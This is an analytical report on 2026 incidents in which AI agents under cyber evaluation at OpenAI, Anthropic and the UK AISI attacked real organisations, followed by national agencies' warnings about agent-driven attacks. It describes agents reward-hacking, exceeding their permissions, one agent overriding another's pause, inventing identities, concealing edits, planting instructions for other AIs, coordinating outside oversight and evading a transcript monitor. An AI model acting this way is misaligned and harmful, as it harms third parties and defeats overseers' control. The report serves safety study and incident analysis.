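| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
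| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The top two reasons also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. OpenAI's later account, from August, is closer to the investigators' account. It still described looking up solutions as a primary driver, but added that most agents already had the right answer and continued because of what they believed about the scorer.

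That belief was wrong. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the secret, so the agents could have submitted it days earlier and passed, and breaking into another company did not improve their score.

The two accounts suggest different precautions. If agents wanted answers, a developer could remove much of the temptation by keeping answer keys off the internet. This would do less to deter agents that wanted to know how their work would be marked. It would not address the interest in credentials and infrastructure that two thirds of the sample showed, since almost any company has both.

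Under either account this was reward hacking, which means gaining a score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Reward hacking usually harms only the developer, who ends up with a misleading score or a model that has learned to cut corners. In July, however, the agents pursued a score by breaking into another company's production systems. This can happen whenever an agent is able to break into a system and has some indication that the system holds something useful, even if it does not.

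### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may only be very hard, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents that cannot finish a task tend to work for a long time, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the message board. This makes it hard to separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of a large allowance of time and computing.

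OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and some training tasks could be completed by cheating. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test, copied the original and received full reward. In another, the agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the site offered no way to do so. It took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time from there. Each reward made similar behaviour more likely, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the model.

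This is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is a rising trend in one training run. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar model trained without such rewards, and says only that the training "may have contributed". It also points out that the problem is hard to remove, because an agent that finds a clever shortcut is often doing what its developer wants, and nobody can check that every task has a proper solution at the scale of modern training.

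The agents' separate attempts to cheat became a joint campaign because they made contact with one another. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to creating their own communication channels. On the message board, agents shared credentials, divided the work and took orders from one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time.

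One agent could also override another's decision to pause. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A developer who tests one agent at a time would miss this kind of failure.

### Would production settings have prevented it?

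OpenAI argues that the agents behaved this way in conditions that its customers never encounter. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that the company uses in its products.

If this is right, propensity would depend heavily on the setting as well as on the model. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the rates before and after or the number of attempts. Its word "can" does not make clear whether the fall was typical or the largest it measured. Its report attributes the result to the settings of ChatGPT in one passage and to those of Codex, its programming agent, in another. The outside investigators did not check the claim because safeguards were not among their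 questions.

The effect of a hundredfold reduction also depends on how many agents are running. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents in July, of which 700 joined the attack, cutting that rate by a factor of 100 would leave seven. Seven agents might never have found one another, in which case harm would have fallen by more than a factor of 100. But if customers ran three million agents under the same conditions, the expected number would be 700 again. Most customers do not set their agents impossible hacking tasks, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, though OpenAI's figure does not show by how much.

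OpenAI has a reason to switch off its classifiers when it measures attack ability, but it is less clear that it must also leave out instructions to stay within the task. If those instructions account for much of the reduction, OpenAI could perhaps have had most of the protection in July and still learned what its models could do. People who set agents to attack others can write their own instructions, so the result is little reassurance about hostile use.

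OpenAI already had AI systems that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on these tests. It also says that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI says that it improved the monitoring used in its investigation specifically to catch the behaviour seen in this incident, so the result is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, staff had an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

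## Claude models enter real systems during tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July 2026 it began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found six runs, from three incidents, in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Five days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident from its own tests, in which a Claude model was responsible for most of the activity.

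The agents in Anthropic's incidents already had internet access, so they did not have to break out of a test environment. Irregular, the company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, had built the environments. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and a misconfiguration left the internet open. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for it. The testers had asked the agents to break into a company, but the access was unintended because the agents broke into the wrong one.

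### The three incidents found in July

In one test, the fictional company had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its intended target, then found the real company's website and attacked it. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds that in the most aggressive run, the model read users' chat histories and deleted a user's account.

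Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped because of it. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the test network. It had already taken about 1,800 actions against the intended target. The attack on the real company ended when its server stopped responding.

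In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the live database of the company that owned the system.

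Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and assumed the security scanners were scripted actors. It was still preparing another package when the session ran out of time.

The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic had not released. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched for it elsewhere. It tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets, mistook some for machines meant for other contestants, and broke into one company's application. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped its attack.

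The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic also missed them until July, although its records contained the evidence and the earliest incident it found dated from April.

### A fourth incident and a wider search

Anthropic's first search missed some of the runs that had internet access. The company found them in August while collecting records for METR, the group that had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in the September assessment.

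An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target, which made the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its allowance of text. In its written reasoning, the model nearly always treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and it never considered whether it had permission.

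Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search result is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain many more such cases. But the people who designed the search already knew about the four incidents, so finding them again is only weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one. The result also doesn't rule out less severe incidents, and it depends on a Claude model's judgement of other Claude models.

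### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic saw the incidents more as a "harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its test) than as a failure of the models' alignment. It argued that the models had been given false information. Anthropic had told them to attack and said they had no internet access, so they concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real target.

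On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) expanded the explanation beyond the operational failure to include two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. However, the post said only that the models "may have" read the evidence in a way that protected their first belief.

The September assessment is firmer, concluding that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that Claude acted recklessly. Anthropic also says it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had written.

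The September account is more convincing because it rests on experiments, but it does not replace the operational explanation. Anthropic still thinks that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. The model would have behaved just as recklessly in a sealed environment, however.

### What the replays found

To find out why the models acted as they did, Anthropic restarted them at chosen points in the original runs, changed some of the information they saw, and counted how often they continued. Most of the replays covered only a few steps, with another Claude model simulating the outside world.

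| Model and moment | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | None | About 45% acted outside the test environment |
| | Added signs that the system was real | Still about 45% |
| | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | None continued by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Research model, on seeing a real company's name | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
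| | A fictitious name instead | None stopped |
| | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | All stopped |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | 69% engaged with its systems |
| | A record showing a long-established business | 67% engaged |
| | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% engaged, nearly all only to read |
| | An instruction from the operator not to enter | None engaged |

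The Mythos 5 result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. At that point in the run, the added signs made the model write that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead just as often. If it had been acting because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. A definite statement that the target was real did stop the original plan, so the model wasn't wholly indifferent to whether its targets were real, but it seems to have treated possible harm as acceptable until somebody proved it.

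Opus 4.7, by contrast, already treated the company as real, so evidence that it was real had almost no effect. Evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had given the permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, it acknowledged every time that it had no permission.

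The research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to be unusual. Anthropic doesn't know whether the model would have stopped eventually in most replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions depended heavily on one another, it might never have stopped. In either case, the model's tendency to stop would have given a company under attack little protection.

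In another experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the individual results it had seen during the run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident clearly did so for about 1%. Anthropic treats the gap as evidence of bias. Some of the gap could be justified, though, because the copies had not seen the instructions describing a simulation, and a model told to expect a simulation should need more evidence to conclude otherwise.

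That excuse fits Mythos 5's answers to questions less well. When asked shortly after committing to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of replays. When asked at the point of publishing the package, many hundreds of actions later, it almost never did, although it had seen far more of the real internet by then. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

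Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools' output described those surroundings as real. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence and does not claim it shows that the model lied.

Reminders also became less effective as Mythos 5 kept working. A message reminding it which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed the message. In runs of more than a thousand actions, a rule that appears only at the start may therefore become much less effective long before the end.

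The models also lacked a working way to quit. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where its target had disappeared, this time telling it that it could end an impossible task without penalty. It gave up within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up in January but could not. As in the Hugging Face case, impossible tasks seem to push agents towards systems they should leave alone. A working option to quit could therefore prevent some incidents with little downside.

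### Re-enactments with newer models

A replay starts from decisions another model has already made, so it's a poor guide to how often a model would get into such a situation by itself. Anthropic therefore built simulated scenarios that models played from the beginning. An AI auditor ran each scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

The first scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting harmful software or breaking into a third party's system. The second scenario used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

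| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic stresses. In the hacking exercise, however, they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the improvement there is mainly a return to the earlier level after one unusually bad model. Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic says Mythos 5 was the most likely to try. The clearest improvement is in the ordinary tasks, where the rate fell to zero with Mythos 5.1.

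Mythos 5 tried to cross a boundary in more than half of its runs on ordinary tasks, such as software engineering, that were impossible by design. This also makes it harder to treat the problem as peculiar to hacking tests, although Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the four incidents is unlikely in normal use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. Nobody knows how often customers set impossible tasks by accident.

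None of the percentages is a forecast, and they are probably inflated because the auditor was looking for trouble. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model had also written, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. A model that did harm only when it was actually in a simulation would endanger no one. But Mythos 5 had given the same justification in July while attacking real companies, so the justification doesn't show that a model would do harm only in simulations.

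Anthropic also re-enacted a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight released models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. This is better evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to attacks on outsiders than what OpenAI published about its own training, because the experiment compares a model trained to cheat with one that was not. However, it was a simulation with deliberately easy exploits.

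For Mythos 5 itself, Anthropic found no single cause, but it found that one training decision probably made matters worse. It had trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that rewarded accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task, and one without them. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because staff found it more usable, and now calls removing them a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy from a halfway point with a wider range of such exercises. The copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

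A model's biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Anthropic says that its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in all three incidents it tested.

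### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI gave its agents internet access to match the conditions of a capable human attacker, and had the developers' classifiers switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the evaluation consisted of 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It later found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

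Most of the actions were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

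In another run, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited effects and the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. The maintainer's caution protected the project's users. No agent tried to escape the sandbox or attack AISI, but the agents had open internet access and could reach outsiders without escaping.

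Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to think there was no solution within the permitted scope. AISI believes near-impossible tasks encourage this kind of behaviour, but says some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

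This incident weakens the July explanation, because nobody had told these agents that they had no internet access. It also weakens some of the reassurance Anthropic gave in September, when it set the UK incident aside for later study and stressed that Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence in Anthropic's own four cases. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 tried to coordinate with other agents and came close to concealing evidence by disguising what it had already done.

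The agent also had more reason to know that it was acting on real systems. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent as reasoning that it was more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". Yet the agent appears to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

AISI examined this pattern in simulated copies of its test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, 23 October, confirms that the actions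 affected real people and organisations.

Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping these cases with OpenAI's. He points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents found a way out, while Anthropic connected its agents to the internet by accident, as Meta did in another case, and AISI connected its agents deliberately. He sees the lack of monitoring as a common failure. That is slightly unfair to AISI, whose general security monitoring raised the alarm after three days, but AISI agrees that it was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

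### METR's review has not appeared

Anthropic and AISI both planned for METR to review their incidents. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement that gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed staff to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend, whereas outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

METR does not appear to have published a report on either organisation's incidents by early December 2026. Two of its other publications on Anthropic could easily be mistaken for one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's August report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.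 METR could publish the main conclusions of that assessment freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The same could happen to a report on the incidents, though it should contain less that a competitor could use.

For now, the detailed evidence about Anthropic's four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how serious they look. Its September findings are more credible than its July ones partly because they are worse for the company. AISI provides some outside support, since it found the same weakness in the same model in its own experiments.

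### Does a mistaken belief excuse the attack?

Suppose an instructor tells a trainee that a row of houses is an empty training ground and orders him to break into one. If the house turns out to belong to someone, the instructor bears most of the blame. But if the trainee finds breakfast on the table and letters addressed to a family, and still searches the drawers, the instructor's claim is no longer much of an excuse.

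At first, Anthropic's models had a similar excuse for believing they were in a simulation. They had been told that the test range was simulated, and a realistic range is supposed to look real. The research model also found some evidence of a simulation, such as replies that seemed too fast to have come from the real internet. Anthropic adds that much of its training takes place in simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right.

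A model's belief that it was in a simulation is a better excuse if the belief was still reasonable after the evidence changed, and if the model would have acted differently without it. Mythos 5 does badly on both counts. It didn't systematically check its surroundings after it reached the internet, and it attacked no less often when there were clear signs that the target was real. The research model has a better excuse because it investigated and eventually stopped, although its judgment of the evidence was biased. Opus 4.7 can't use this excuse because its mistake was about whether it had permission, which it never checked.

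Mythos 5 should also have given more weight to the chance that it was attacking real systems. In one replay, it put that chance at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead. Even a 5% chance of attacking strangers is a strong reason to stop when the only downside of stopping is a failed test. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in 7% of cases and withdrew the admission in 56%.

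"Belief" and "excuse" may be the wrong words for a language model, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. But the cause of the attacks still affects how developers can prevent them. If false information caused the attacks, accurate instructions should prevent most of them. If the model tends to explain away obstacles to its goal, accurate instructions will help less, and developers will also need to change its training. The replays partly support both explanations, since plain statements and prohibitions worked, while hints and old reminders often failed.

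None of this reduces the harm to the victim. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked lost control of its users' data, whether the model thought it was playing a game, working with a partner or breaking in. The company had not agreed to the test and could not have corrected the model's mistake. In a risk assessment, a false belief therefore belongs under propensity rather than consequence, because it affects how often an agent attacks.

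Even in those cases, the false belief is only partly reassuring. It would lower the risk in ordinary use if agents rarely mistook real systems for simulations outside tests. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output identifies the situation as a test. People can also create the false belief deliberately. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign lied to Claude about the purpose of its work. If a model will attack anything it takes for a simulation, such operators could also try telling it that real targets are simulated.

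## What national agencies confirmed in late 2026

In late November and early December 2026, several national cyber security agencies announced that attackers were using AI agents against real organisations, even though such agencies rarely have records of what an attacker's agent did and wrote. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had such records of their own agents, but a national agency usually hears about an attack from the victim, who sees only what happened on its own machines.

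### Switzerland's changing count

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced its first confirmed cases on 24 November. The NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes attacks "with the assistance of an AI agent" on companies and on critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors. The NCSC said all the attacks it knew of had succeeded. It said such agents exploit guessable passwords and known software flaws, so the methods were familiar and the main change was speed.

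The figures then changed twice in eight days. Constantin reports that the agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the first figures to the public broadcaster SRF on 26 November. The later figures, also from SRF, appear in Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026).

| Date of the count | Attacks | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | No number given | All |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 |
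| 2 December | 10 | 3 |

The headline of Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) put the attackers' success rate at 100% on 25 November. The rate was 80% a day later and 30% by 2 December. It probably fell because people notice successful attacks first, when data goes missing, and not because the agents got worse. A failed attempt may leave only a few lines in a log that nobody reads until a warning prompts them to look. Even 30% is probably too high, since many failures are never reported to the agency.

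The drop from four break-ins to three is harder to explain. The December count may leave out small and medium-sized companies, some of which had come forward voluntarily in November. Two of November's four break-ins were at infrastructure operators, so if only those two were still counted, one new case would bring the total to three. This is a guess, and the agency may instead have reclassified a case.

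Three of the five November cases involved operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland covers electricity, drinking water and telecoms. The December list consists of six cantonal authorities, two financial companies, an IT service provider and an educational institution. The attackers got into one of the authorities, the IT provider and the educational institution. If the list includes November's three infrastructure cases, none of them was at a power or water company. Schütz said in November that there had been no major outages. He does not expect an "apocalypse" of attacks, although he says they are becoming faster and more intense.

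Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. The agency told Corriere del Ticino that Switzerland could become a target depending on the geopolitical situation (*Per la prima volta ciberattacchi alle infrastrutture critiche*, 2026), but this judgement about future risk is not evidence that a foreign state was behind these cases.

The NCSC does not name victims, but the University of Lugano disclosed its own breach. In mid-November, attackers took data on about 8,000 of its users. Alan Valnegri, the university's operational director, said that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and used a flaw in software for making forms. Netzwoche reports that the logs pointed to automation because the attacker had opened all the files at the same time. That is good evidence that the attacker was not a person clicking through folders. But an ordinary script can also copy many files at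 once, so the published evidence supports automation much better than it supports an AI agent.

The NCSC does not explain how it established that agents were involved in the other cases. It shares technical signs of these tools with infrastructure operators, so it can presumably compare a victim's logs against them. "Confirmed" here means that the agency accepts the finding, which outsiders cannot check.

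### Italy, Canada and Britain

On 23 November, Italy's national response team, CSIRT Italia, warned of more elaborate campaigns, in which several agents worked in parallel and compromised large numbers of systems within a few hours, according to *AI Agents Are Now Hacking Critical Infrastructure on Their Own* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, a coordinating agent assigned tasks to five others, which together covered every stage of the attack. CSIRT Italia linked 81 software flaws to the campaigns.

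A victim would have trouble seeing this division of labour, because six agents and one fast program can leave similar traces. CSIRT Italia may have obtained the attackers' software or records, or it may have inferred the division from how the software normally works. Such an inference would be weaker evidence, because an operator can change how the software runs.

Italian news reports vary in how firmly they present the findings. Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) reports that CSIRT Italia described a "scenario" in which many systems are compromised within hours, a word that could mean a possibility or an observed event. The headline of Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) refers to "traces" of agents in attacks in Italy. Andrea Quacivi, director of the national cybersecurity agency, told executives that attacks had changed "as we are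 observing", so he was talking about real attacks. Faisal gives no number of Italian victims and mentions no disrupted service.

Sky TG24 also mentions tampering with refrigerated supply chains in France, Italy and elsewhere, which would be physical disruption of the kind missing from the Swiss cases. It cites the tampering as an example of serious hacking in general and does not attribute it to agents, though immediately afterwards it describes AI as multiplying attackers' abilities.

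There is much less evidence from Canada and Britain. Faisal reports that Canada's cyber security centre issued a similar warning on 21 November, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a rise since September in attacks using autonomous tools. Faisal gives no figures for the rise, so it could be from two attacks to four or from 200 to 400. Part of it could also come from investigators learning to recognise the tools.

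### The FBI's warning

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, warns of campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide, in several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. The attackers used agents for many stages of an intrusion, from surveying a target to stealing its data.

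The FBI uses the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order from the Trump administration requires it to, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The term is not a claim about how capable the agents were.

The FBI explains more about its evidence than the Swiss agency does. It relied on its own investigations and on reports from victims and others. It lists behaviour that suggests an agent: quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and use of passwords discovered during the attack. It also describes scripts on the attackers' infrastructure. Like the files recovered in the Zhuhai and Taiwan campaigns, these scripts can include preparations that never reached a victim. A script on an attacker's machine also doesn't by itself show whether an agent or a person decided to run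 it.

Skinner notes that the FBI did not name the targeted agencies, identify the attackers or announce any arrests. It also did not say how many incidents there were, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News. Earlier that week, CISA had said that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. Numerous attacks on that many kinds of organisation are serious, but the word is too vague to use in estimating a rate.

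Skinner's article also mentions a cybersecurity incident at the US Department of Agriculture. She does not report that AI agents caused it, so it should not count as disruption from the campaigns the FBI warned about.

An FBI alert of 13 November dated malicious use of one tool to at least August, while the December warning dates the wider campaigns to at least October. Both can be true if a few attackers tried the tool before the campaigns began. ThreatRoundup reports that the tool's code disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but that a search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed control panels for it. Ninety per cent of them first appeared in the records after the code was removed, though some may have existed earlier without being recorded. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers. The removal clearly did not make the tool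 unavailable, but the number of panels does not show how many attackers used it or how many attacks they carried out.

The NCSC similarly says that the number of attack agents reachable over the internet has almost doubled since October. That supports its expectation of more attacks, but this figure, too, counts tools rather than attacks.

The warnings are also not fully independent of one another. On 13 November the FBI published details for recognising one tool, and the Canadian, Italian and Swiss warnings followed within eleven days. The NCSC says it is in constant contact with international partners. If agencies and companies began looking for the same signs after the FBI's alert, the number of known cases would have risen even if the number of attacks had not. The break-ins would still be real, but their clustering in late November would be weak evidence of a surge in attacks.

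The agencies give similar advice: take unnecessary systems off the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and install urgent fixes quickly, within 24 hours in the Swiss case. The FBI also wants organisations to isolate affected systems and cancel stolen passwords automatically, and have staff review the decision afterwards. The 24-hour deadline is risky because hurried patches can cause outages, as apparently happened at the NSA.

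### Proving that an agent did it

The breach of a Spanish company shows how hard it is to attribute an attack on a single victim to an agent. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 17 September that an autonomous agent had scanned the company for weaknesses and then accessed files and data. The investigation was ongoing, so the attribution was provisional. A person using conventional tools would normally also scan first and then access files, so the sequence alone does little to identify an agent.

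Speed is better evidence, but how strongly it points to an agent depends on how common agents already are. Suppose 90% of attacks by agents come in rapid bursts, as do 30% of attacks by people using ordinary scripts. If agents carry out one attack in ten, a burst has a 25% chance of coming from an agent. If they carry out half of all attacks, the chance is 75%. An investigator would need to know how common agents are to interpret a burst, but the agencies are trying to find that out themselves.

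The FBI's point about failed requests is more useful, because simple scripts don't adapt to errors. If 60% of agent attacks adapted and only 5% of other attacks did, an attack that adapted would have about a 57% chance of coming from an agent, even if agents carried out just one attack in ten. Skilled people also adapt, but seldom within seconds and for hours on end, so speed and adaptation together are stronger evidence than either alone. Investigators who rely on speed could also miss attacks in which an agent worked no faster than a person, so the official counts may be too low or too high.

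None of these signs shows who chose the target. If a person spends five minutes reading an agent's findings and then approves the next step, the victim may see only a pause in activity.

Investigators can correctly find that an AI agent carried out an intrusion and still draw the wrong conclusion about who was behind it. In July, Hugging Face correctly recognised an autonomous agent system but did not know that the activity was an OpenAI test. The NCSC notes that security specialists use the same kinds of agents to test networks, so some traces could come from a legitimate test or one that reached the wrong company. Such tests are unlikely to explain ten Swiss cases in a few weeks, but they could explain any one of them.

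Victims may also prefer to blame an AI agent. A company that lost customer data through an old flaw may find it less embarrassing to describe an attacker nobody could have expected. There is no evidence that any victim in these cases did this, but the possibility is a reason for agencies to publish how they checked the reports.

### "On their own"

The NCSC wrote that "the attackers used" agents and that the attacks took place with an agent's "assistance". In a headline about the Swiss and Italian warnings, however, Faisal describes agents hacking critical infrastructure "on their own". Kleinschmidt (2026), in *«Wendepunkt»: Erstmals greifen KI-Agenten kritische Infrastrukturen in der Schweiz an*, also describes the agents as the attackers.

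The press wording has some basis, because the NCSC also says that such agents independently look for flaws, choose tools, evaluate the results and carry out the next steps. That is close to level 3 on the four-level scale, where a person sets only the goal. But the NCSC is describing what the agents can do in general. It doesn't establish how much freedom they had in each Swiss case, and "assistance" could describe anything from level 1 to level 3.

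The FBI's phrase "largely automated" is stronger, but it still allows for human involvement. The FBI describes "threat actors" who have turned AI into a weapon, and The Hacker News reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) begins with a fair paraphrase, "limited human involvement", but puts the details under the heading "Without a Human in the Loop", which implies no human involvement at all.

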